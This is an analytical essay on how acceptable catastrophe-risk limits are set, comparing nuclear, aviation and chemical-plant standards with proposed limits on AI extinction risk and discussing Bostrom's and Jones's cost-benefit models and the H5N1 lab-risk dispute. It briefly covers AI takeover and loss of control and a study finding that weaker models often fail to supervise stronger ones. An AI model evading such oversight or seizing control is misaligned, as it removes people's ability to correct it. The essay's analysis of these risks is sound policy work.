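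Bethe never accepted Compton's figure. In reply to a 1975 article that revived the story, he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". These explanations don't fit together well, since the first blames Buck and the second blames Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected Buck's article. Bethe had suggested why Compton might have said it in a 1991 interview with Horgan, explaining that the worry had never gone away because Compton hadn't seen the detailed calculations.

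As a precedent, the three-in-a-million figure shows only what one senior scientist was prepared to tolerate in wartime. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than died on an average day of the war. Nobody outside the project had a say, and Kent makes a similar complaint about later physics experiments, where scientists and administrators decided case by case what risk was acceptable. He argues that society should agree on limits in advance.

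### How regulators set their limits

Regulators of ordinary industrial dangers publish their limits, and usually their reasons. The safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986 say that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to either its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident or their existing risk of dying from cancer. At the American death rates of the time, this came to about 0.5 deaths per million people a year from accidents and 2 per million a year from cancer. The Commission reasoned that living near a plant should not add significantly to anyone's risk, and that nuclear power should be no more dangerous than other ways of making electricity.

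Deaths are hard to predict, so nuclear regulators also use targets for the accidents that could cause them. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give the US limits as 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. A plant that barely meets the first limit can meet the second only if at most one in 100 core-damage accidents leads to a large release. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter, at 1 in 100,000.

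These limits apply to each reactor. If 100 reactors all ran at the American limit, the country could expect one damaged core per century.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sorts risks into bands, which it set out for nuclear power in 1988 and later applied to other industries. It normally treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for workers, because only the most dangerous jobs carry that much risk. For the public the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, because other people impose the risk on them. The Executive calls a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable", because people already have, on average over a lifetime, about a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year from all causes, so an extra 1 in a million hardly matters.

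Between the bands, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal explained this phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner who died when a tunnel wall collapsed, ruling that an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Behrens and Özcan describe how nuclear operators make this argument in a safety case and the regulator judges each plant individually. An operator whose plant carries a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year must still fit a cheap valve that would halve the risk, even though the plant is already under the limit.

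The best-known aviation limit is one in a billion per flight hour for each type of failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely. Regulators worked it out from past accidents. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them. The implied limit for the whole aircraft is therefore 100 times higher than the limit for a single type of failure.

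The regulators set these numbers by comparing a new danger with ones people already lived with, or with a safety record they wanted to improve. None of the numbers came from a general theory of how much risk is too much.

### From one plant to everyone alive

Suppose a technology exposes all eight billion people to the risk that Britain calls broadly acceptable, one in a million a year. The expected number of deaths is

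8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 a year.

At a chemical plant with 1,000 neighbours, limiting each neighbour's risk of death to one in a million per year allows one expected death in 1,000 years. This limit keeps the number of deaths low mainly because few people live next to any given plant.

Many people would still think a technology safe if it caused 8,000 separate deaths a year. Roads, by comparison, kill more than a million people a year. But a limit on individual risk treats those 8,000 deaths the same as a one in a million chance each year that everybody dies at once, because each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases.

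Most regulators who have considered large accidents set stricter limits on them than on smaller ones. They draw a curve that shows how often accidents may kill at least a given number of people, and the allowed frequency falls as deaths rise. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the risk the country had tolerated from the oil and chemical plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. The Dutch government's guideline for hazardous plants allowed accidents with 10 or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents with 100 or more at most once in 10 million. Ten times as many deaths required a frequency 100 times lower because the Dutch authorities wanted extra protection against large disasters.

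Nobody designed these curves for human extinction, and extending them that far gives strange results. If the British limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would allow a disaster that killed eight billion people at most about once in 800 billion years. The Dutch rule would allow a yearly chance of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³, 80 billion times smaller. For an accident with 50 deaths, the two limits differ by a factor of only 500. The limit for extinction depends almost entirely on the curve's slope, which was chosen with gas explosions in mind.

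Some of the reasons for being stricter about large accidents don't apply to extinction. A disaster with hundreds of deaths overwhelms hospitals and destroys trust in the authorities, but these harms affect survivors, and extinction would leave none. Other reasons apply more strongly to extinction. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and engineers fix the next plane, which makes later passengers safer, but no one could learn from an accident that killed everyone.

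Extinction would also prevent all future lives. Kent calculates that 10¹⁷ more people would live if humans survived on Earth for another billion years, with a population of ten billion and lifespans of 100 years. If they count equally, extinction is ten million times as bad as the immediate deaths alone. British policy on nuclear waste already gave future people at least as much protection as the living. But that policy protects people who will exist, and Kent accepts that it is unclear who bears the loss when people never come to exist.

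Kent suggests asking whether a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed almost everyone and left the planet habitable. The immediate death tolls are nearly equal, so anyone who answers yes must place great value on the future. People who answer no still have the deaths of those alive now to consider. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, has some sympathy with the argument from future generations but now calls it "an impractical detour", since the deaths of everyone alive today are reason enough to act.

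Kent derived a limit on the annual risk of extinction from the British rules on radioactive waste, under which a risk of killing about five people had to stay below one in a million a year. Killing the six billion people then alive would be about a billion times as bad, so its probability should be a billion times lower, well below 10⁻¹⁵. Including future generations lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

No safety argument is reliable enough to show that a risk is below Kent's limit, just as none could establish the 10⁻⁴⁰ once mentioned for the Large Hadron Collider. A regulator who took the limit literally would have to prohibit any activity for which someone could describe a barely plausible route to extinction. Kent replies that research could often reduce the known risks much further before an experiment starts, and that a policy can change if it proves unworkable.

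Some physicists involved in the collider debate proposed a looser standard, the "asteroid test". The probability that an asteroid large enough to threaten extinction hits the Earth is roughly one in 100 million a year, and the probability of extinction is perhaps one in a billion if people might survive the impact. On this view, an artificial risk below one in a billion a year is acceptable because the natural risk is already larger. Kent objected that everyone's eventual death from natural causes doesn't entitle a factory to kill its neighbours. This seems a sound objection to calling such a risk acceptable, but the test is still useful for setting priorities, because a government that spends nothing on asteroids would find it hard to justify spending heavily on a smaller danger.

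### Levels proposed for AI

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a hypothetical aircraft company whose head of safety announces a one in ten chance that the next generation of planes ends in catastrophe. Almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Few people have said what level of risk they would accept from AI, and their answers differ enormously.

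In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that if society accepts a one in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction from AI must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. American policy allows core damage 1,000 times as often, and the same reasoning from that limit would give between one in 100,000 and one in a million. But Russell's range is also lenient, because it treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times as bad as a meltdown, and extinction is far worse than that.

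Häggström considers a one in a million chance that the release of a new AI model kills everyone. That means 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Häggström still doesn't treat the calculation as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has set a much higher limit, and would not halt AI development over a chance of extinction below 2 percent. Aaronson calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter", and accepts that much risk partly because AI might prevent other disasters.

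Häggström warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to each new model. If every release carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

The AI Futures Project based its example of 1 percent per company per month on how low it thought the United States could push the risk without falling behind China. It put that at 40 percent for the whole transition and divided it among three companies. The project calls the result "enormously high" and contrasts it with aviation's one in a billion. The limit for all of an airliner's systems together, one in 10 million per hour, is a fairer comparison. At that rate, a plane that flew non-stop for a month would have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of a catastrophic failure, which is about 140 times lower than 1 percent, and only a few hundred lives would be at stake.

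The proposals are easier to compare over a single year:

| Proposal | As stated | Chance in one year | Expected deaths if it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million, treated here as yearly | Unchanged | 8 to 80 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level, applied to everyone | 1 in a million a year | Unchanged | 8,000 |
| Häggström's example | 1 in a million per release | 1 in 100,000, with ten releases a year | 80,000 |
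| Aaronson | 2% in total | 0.2%, if spread over ten years | 16 million |
| AI Futures Project | 1% per company per month | 11% for one company, 30% for three | 900 million to 2.4 billion |

The last row overstates the deaths, since the AI Futures Project counts any irreversible AI takeover, and people might survive one. Even so, the project's limit for one company is over ten million times higher than the looser of Russell's two figures. The three sources disagree less than this gap suggests, because Russell describes a risk that society could accept, Aaronson describes a gamble that might be worth taking, and the AI Futures Project describes the best that one government might manage while others race ahead. A government could adopt a limit of 1 percent a month as an emergency measure and still regard the remaining risk as intolerable. It would need to say so, because companies that met the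 limit would otherwise call themselves safe.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant". PC Gamer quotes him defining it as "the probability that we will lose control" over a superintelligent AI. The name is slightly misleading, since Compton's number was a limit and Tegmark's is an estimate. It also would not be constant, because it depends on the precautions that developers take. Tegmark's own estimate is about 90 percent, far above every limit in the table.

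*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) took a first step towards calculating such a number. The researchers had AI models play four games in which one model tried to supervise another, and used the results to predict how often supervision would succeed against a much more capable model. They set the gap between the two at 400 points on the rating scale used in chess, which makes the stronger player a ten to one favourite. The predicted success rate was 52 percent in a debating game and between 9 and 14 percent in the other three. Losing one of these games is not a catastrophe, so the results can't be compared directly with a limit on the risk of catastrophe. But they don't support a claim that supervision alone could bring that risk anywhere near one in a million.

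### Limits without failure data

Some experts doubt that AI can have limits like those for reactors and planes. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports objections raised at a meeting at the 2025 AI Action Summit. Frontier AI systems are new and constantly changing, there is little data on past incidents, and the systems have too many uses for anyone to list everything that might go wrong. Aircraft engineers can calculate a one-in-a-billion risk from the failure rates of parts, much as Rasmussen's team calculated reactor risks, but AI developers have no such rates.

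A regulator relying on experience alone would need about three million years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk is below one in a million.

Other participants at the meeting replied that nuclear power was also new when regulators began to discuss limits. This is true, but the nuclear record is less reassuring than they implied. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) contrasts claims of one failure per million reactor-years with the several accidents that had occurred in the world's 15,000 reactor-years of operation. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima make at least five, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. Many of the reactors were older than the designs behind the most optimistic claims. Still, regulators set numerical limits long before they could check them against experience,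 and the industry as a whole has done worse than the American limit of one per 10,000 reactor-years.

The lack of data makes it hard to prove that an AI system meets a strict limit on risk, but that doesn't mean the limit should be looser. Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, so not knowing the risk is a reason against release. This is the stricter of the two versions of Compton's rule.

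That rule would have stopped the first nuclear reactors too, if it had been applied to every new technology. The case for it is stronger when the first failure could kill everyone. Early reactors could fail without doing that, and engineers learned from the failures how to build better ones. Regulators can likewise start with a rough limit for some dangers from AI, such as fraud and many cyberattacks, and correct it as incidents accumulate, but they can't do this for extinction. Russell has asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, NDTV reported, which allows for this difference.

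Regulators may not need better data to judge whether a technology meets the strictest or loosest limits. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project put the risk by 2100 at 0.12 percent. Spread evenly over those years, that is about 1 in 64,000 a year, which is 16 times Britain's "broadly acceptable" level and over 1,000 times the looser of Russell's figures. Even the concerned group's 20 percent could meet a limit of 1 percent per company per month. If all that risk fell within 18 months and three companies shared it equally, each would run a risk of about 0.4 percent a month. The experts' disagreement matters most for a limit in between, such as Aaronson's 2 percent, because the sceptics' estimate is below it and the concerned group's is ten times higher.

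## Weighing catastrophe against benefits

Limits on risk often ignore how much good the risky activity might do. Yet patients accept a 1 in 20 chance of dying in an operation because it may save their lives, and they would not accept that risk for a bus ride. The usual way to compare risks and benefits is an expected-value test, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and selects the option with the highest total.

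The simplest case is a single choice between building a technology and never building it. Let V₁ be the value of the future if the technology works and V₀ the value if nobody builds it. If a catastrophe counts as zero and has probability x, building is better when

(1 − x) V₁ > V₀, or x < 1 − V₀/V₁.

If success would make the future twice as good, the cut-off is a 50 percent chance of catastrophe; if it would make the future 1 percent better, the cut-off is about 1 percent. The test requires people to agree on x, the size of the improvement, whereas some rules for handling expert disagreement don't use expected values at all. Even people who agree on x can get very different answers, depending on what they count as valuable.

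### Forty years of life or 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applied the test to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He counted only the years of life that people now alive can expect. The average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumed that a safe superintelligence would defeat ageing and hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If launching the AI carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

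(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

Even at a 90 percent risk of extinction, the average person could expect 140 years of life, more than three times as many as without the AI.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ m₁)/(q₁ m₀).

Here m₀ is a person's yearly hazard of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. A constant hazard m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so q/m is life expectancy weighted by quality.

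Suppose superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, because ageing proved too hard to cure. Then m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/60, and the cut-off falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. The cut-off rises to 67 percent if life after the launch is twice as good, and to 93 percent if it is ten times as good.

Bostrom concludes that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and the comparison should include these deaths. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he added that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be misleading. The paper's simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise at that level of risk.

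One reason for caution is that people may not value the 1,000th year of life as much as the next one. Bostrom thinks few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Some of his later models therefore give each extra year less weight, and most of them discount future years by 3 percent a year. Discounting alone shrinks the 40 years to the equivalent of about 18 and the 1,400 years to about 33, which lowers the cut-off from 97 percent to 44. This is consistent with Bostrom's results for a world in which safety never improves, where, with the discount, launching is better than never launching at a 20 percent risk but worse at 50 percent.

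### Why greater wealth justifies so little risk

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In a 2024 journal article, the economist Charles Jones modeled how much extinction risk this would justify. In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he assumed that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction.

Jones estimated that a year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of death is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain from using the AI, so people should keep using it. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop once it is worth ten times a year's consumption.

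When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent by γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

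The answer depends just as much on the hazard. If the hazard is 2 percent a year, the risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption. That is more than the gain, so people should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1. Few experts could say with any confidence whether the hazard is 1 percent or 2 percent.

In Jones's second model, AI brings a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt it, followed by permanently faster growth. The cut-off comes from the same test as before, with V₀ and V₁ as the total wellbeing of the population without and with AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones also tried an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite, and a version of each case in which AI halves the death rate.

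| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because the benefit from consumption has a ceiling. With γ at 2, a year of life at today's American living standards is worth 6 units and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. Going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of up to one in seven, or 14 percent, if living standards would otherwise stay the same. But ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that improvement, which halves the largest justifiable risk to 7 percent.

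This ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life. A person who lives to 200 instead of 100 gets twice as many years, each worth 6 or 7 units. Jones describes deaths from disease and from AI as "in the same units", so a lower chance of one can offset a higher chance of the other. This is why halving the death rate raises the cut-off from 7 percent to 30 percent.

Jones finds a γ of 1 or less unappealing, because infinite consumption would then justify any risk short of certain extinction. With the higher values that economists more often use, the case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on medical advances. An AI boom that made everyone rich without curing any disease would justify a risk of a few percent at most. Poor people could reasonably accept more risk, since extra consumption does them more good.

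### Spending money to lower the risk

Jones later asked how much people should pay to make AI safer, assuming that someone will build it. US government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

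*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes in its main case a 1 percent chance of extinction within about ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

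Nobody knows how much each dollar of spending would reduce the risk, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. But in a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it.

One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, more than 3,000 times the budget that the Institute for Progress recommends for the government's AI standards centre. The conclusion that safety deserves far more money seems fairly secure, but the exact percentage seems uncertain. People could also accept slower growth in exchange for safety, as they did in the pandemic, so Jones's argument also supports a slowdown if it would reduce the risk enough.

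### How large is the benefit, and who gets it?

Bostrom admitted on LessWrong that he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. Without discounting, though, his result holds even with a much lower figure. If a superintelligence that spared humanity had only a one in ten chance of defeating ageing, and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, people could expect 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the cut-off would still be 77 percent.

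The average is also 176 years if ageing is certain to end but only one person in ten gets the treatment. The cut-off is the same, but nine people in ten would risk their lives for somebody else's benefit. One reader on LessWrong imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by about 0.0005 years, and the cut-off would fall to about 1 in 80,000. Relying on the 97 percent figure therefore also requires a prediction about politics and the price of medicine.

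Other readers objected that extinction is not the worst possible outcome. For example, AI could leave a few people in control of everyone else forever, and long lives in servitude could be worse than death. In the formula, such a future has a negative value instead of zero. If it lasted as long as the good future and were as bad as that future is good, the cut-off would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent.

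### "Never" is not the only alternative

Launching a technology now can be much better than never launching it and still be a serious mistake, because waiting may be better than either. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent today, but ten years of safety work would lower it to 10 percent. Launching today gives people an average of 700 more years of life, compared with 40 if the technology is never launched. Waiting ten years gives an average of about 990, even after counting the roughly one-fifth of the population who would die in the meantime.

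Bostrom accepts this. Most of his paper is about when to launch, and in many of its models the best choice is a delay of months or a few years. The 97 percent result is an argument against a permanent ban, or a pause that might become one, but not against a pause that will end.

Ordinary medicine might also defeat ageing without superintelligence. One of the better objections on LessWrong is that Bostrom considered this possibility but never estimated how likely it is. If the chance is one in five, people can expect 312 years without superintelligence (0.2 × 1,400 + 0.8 × 40), and the cut-off falls from 97 percent to 78 percent. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but agreed that faster progress would be a good reason to wait longer for superintelligence.

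Less powerful AI might provide some of the same benefits. Another reader objected that people don't have to choose between a superintelligence that solves nearly every problem and no hope of better medicine and government. The strength of this objection depends on how much of the research needs an AI that could also take over. If narrower systems could find most of the cures, V₀ and V₁ would be much closer together, and the acceptable risk would be much lower.

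### Gambling with other people's lives

A surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, but a company that launches a superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including those who object. Häggström compares the launch to a taxi driver's offer to jump a rising drawbridge, although the driver, unlike the company, asks the passenger first. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. The example doesn't help much in deciding how much risk is worth taking, because five minutes is a trivial benefit compared with centuries of life.

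In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström wants the approval of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. He also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what people want. If asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, most people would probably reject the question rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. Bostrom defends the calculation as a way to inform a decision, whoever makes it, much as a patient can use a doctor's figures and still refuse the operation.

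One reply to the demand for consent is that people constantly endanger others without asking. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites driving to work and passing on the flu, and concludes that the argument has to be about the size of the risk. This reply defeats an absolute rule against endangering others. It is much weaker against Häggström's demand, because drivers impose tiny risks on each other under traffic laws that voters can change, whereas extinction would be irreversible.

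A better reply is that a pause also imposes losses on people who have not agreed to it. On LessWrong, one reader compared a government that holds up medical progress to someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint. Another replied that a delayed cure is a lost benefit, whereas a factory that gives its neighbours cancer harms them. Whichever comparison is fairer, some cancer patients who might otherwise have lived would die during a pause, and many of them would want development to continue despite the risk.

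The formula shows how much people's interests differ. If superintelligence adds 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 10 years left gains from a launch if the risk of catastrophe is below 67 percent, while a child with 70 years left gains only if it is below 22 percent. At a 40 percent risk, a launch would favor the older person at the child's expense, and a permanent ban would do the reverse. The principle of consent doesn't determine whose interests should come first, but it is a strong reason not to leave the choice to a company that would profit from a launch.

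### When future generations count

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, and he doesn't claim that this is the right view of ethics. In 2013 he had argued that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, because so many people could live in the future.

The view that only existing people matter has serious defenders, but *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* describes a well-known difficulty with it. The view seems to permit parents to have a child whose life is barely worth living when they could have had a different child with a wonderful life, since neither child exists yet to be wronged. A growing number of philosophers accept that conclusion, and others have found versions of the view that avoid it.

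One participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* proposed a simpler test, in which everyone in the world becomes infertile but otherwise lives a long and happy life. Humanity would die out, yet there would be no loss in a sum that counts only the living. The participant was confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones, and often leave future citizens with large debts. This shows that governments care less about future people, but they may still care about them to some degree.

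Another reader noticed that Bostrom's simple model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would find the plan monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a risky technology, and that the plan would produce very unequal outcomes. Both points are reasonable, but a sum of expected years of life includes neither, so the decision can't rest on that sum alone.

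It takes only a small change to the formula to include future people. Let L₀ and L₁ be the years that a person now alive can expect without and with superintelligence, and let F be the number of future years of life per person now alive. If future generations would live equally well either way, launching is better when

x < (L₁ − L₀)/(L₁ + F).

The table assumes that each future generation consists of eight billion people who live for 75 years. The last row uses Kent's figure for a human future of a billion years.

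| Future people counted | Cut-off if AI gives the living 1,400 years | Cut-off if AI gives them 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 33% |
| 10 generations | 63% | 2.5% |
| 100 generations | 15% | 0.26% |
| 1,000 generations | 1.8% | 0.027% |
| 10¹⁷ people living 100 years each | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 60 million |

The cut-off can be low even for someone who values future people less than the living. Counting 1,000 generations at 1 percent of the weight of the living gives the same result as counting ten generations in full. Someone who gives the 10¹⁷ people in the last row a thousandth of the usual weight would still refuse any risk above about 0.1 percent.

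These figures would be too low if superintelligence also improved the lives of future people. Jones tested this by discounting the future much less. With infinite consumption, γ at 2 and no change in the death rate, this lowered the cut-off from 7 percent to 3 percent. When AI also halved the death rate, discounting less raised the cut-off from 30 percent to 91 percent, partly because Jones kept the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths made the population grow permanently faster. In a simpler example, with the same number of births each year and lives twice as long, the cut-off was 50 percent.

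Future people would also benefit if superintelligence protected humanity from other dangers. Suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance of extinction from other causes without superintelligence, and a safe superintelligence would eliminate that risk. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future should then accept a risk of extinction from AI of up to 10 percent, if the only alternative is never to build it.

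If people can build the technology later, most of these benefits will still be available to future generations, so the case for hurrying depends mainly on the people who would die in the meantime. With Bostrom's numbers, a one-year delay would deprive 62 million people of about 1,360 years of life each, or 84 billion years in total. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 10 trillion years of life in Kent's billion-year future. Anyone who gives that future full weight should therefore accept the delay for even that small an improvement in safety, unless the extra year carries a similar risk of extinction from something else.

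## Deciding when experts disagree about the probability

Every test that weighs risk against benefit requires a probability of catastrophe, and experts sometimes give probabilities that differ by a factor of millions, as they did in a dispute about laboratory viruses. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two research groups, one led by the virologist Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The groups wanted to learn which mutations to look for in wild strains. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

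### Once in 1,000 years or once in 33 billion

Two public-health researchers, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger by multiplying two probabilities. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four accidental infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent a year for each laboratory. Simple models suggested that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak between 5 and 60 percent of the time. The chance of a pandemic is then

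0.002 × 0.05 to 0.002 × 0.6,

or roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the altered virus would kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did such work.

In January 2015, Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, recalculated the risk for the Rotterdam laboratory, where ten people had access. The answer was less than one escape in 33 billion years, which is about seven times the age of the Earth. For a laboratory of that size, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Eight changes account for the whole gap:

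| Change to the 2014 estimate | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses | 4 | None of the four infections involved a virus, so Fouchier used "less than one" |
| Count by worker, with ten workers | 3.4 | The average laboratory in the data had 34 people with access |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated workers | 2.9 | Flu vaccine prevents about 65% of infections |
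| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | The drug prevents about 80% of infections |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated, treated workers | 100 | Assumption, with some clinical support |
| Quarantine after any exposure | 100 | Assumes contact with one person or none, instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

The three largest factors together lower the risk 100,000-fold, and Fouchier had not measured any of them. Without them, the gap would be about 400-fold.

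In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 arbitrary and found no data behind the factor of 100 for quarantine. From clinical studies, they estimated that vaccination and drugs make an infected person 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some precautions twice, because many workers in the original accident data were already vaccinated.

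The lack of viral infections in the data is weak evidence too. Zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a true rate as high as about 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 percent, which is not much lower than the original 0.2 percent. Viruses have also escaped from laboratories elsewhere. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists outbreaks of SARS linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

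A deeper problem is common cause failure, which also occurs in reactors. One mistake can defeat most of the precautions at once, so their factors can't simply be multiplied. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they believed it was harmless. Airtight cabinets and vaccinated colleagues in that laboratory don't protect someone who opens a tube of the material in another building. Suppose this leads to an infection once in 100,000 years, and 5 percent of such infections spread. The risk from this route alone would then be one in 2 million a year, over 16,000 times the upper end of Fouchier's range.

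A purpose-built laboratory with vaccinated staff is surely safer than an average one, so the 2014 range is probably too high for Rotterdam. But the estimate of one escape in 33 billion years is not believable, because it ignores the chance of an ordinary mistake that the calculation omits.

The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. Fouchier had earlier called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but he now argued that a strain adapted to ferrets would spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that this would also weaken the case for the research. If only one in four such strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall by three-quarters, but three out of four warnings based on their mutations would be false alarms, so the same assumption has to be used to estimate both the risk and the benefit.

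The gap matters because several laboratories do this work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening* cites a count of 14 in 2017. At the 2014 estimate, 14 laboratories would cause a pandemic about once every 70 to 700 years. By Fouchier's count, natural pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the last century, so the laboratories could add substantially to the natural risk. At Fouchier's estimate, they would add almost nothing.

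### What the US government did

Flu researchers first paused the work themselves, announcing a 60-day halt in early 2012 that lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government halted new funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. About 18 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) may have met the definition. Lipsitch and Inglesby published their estimate in support of the government's pause two months after it began, so the estimate can't have caused it.

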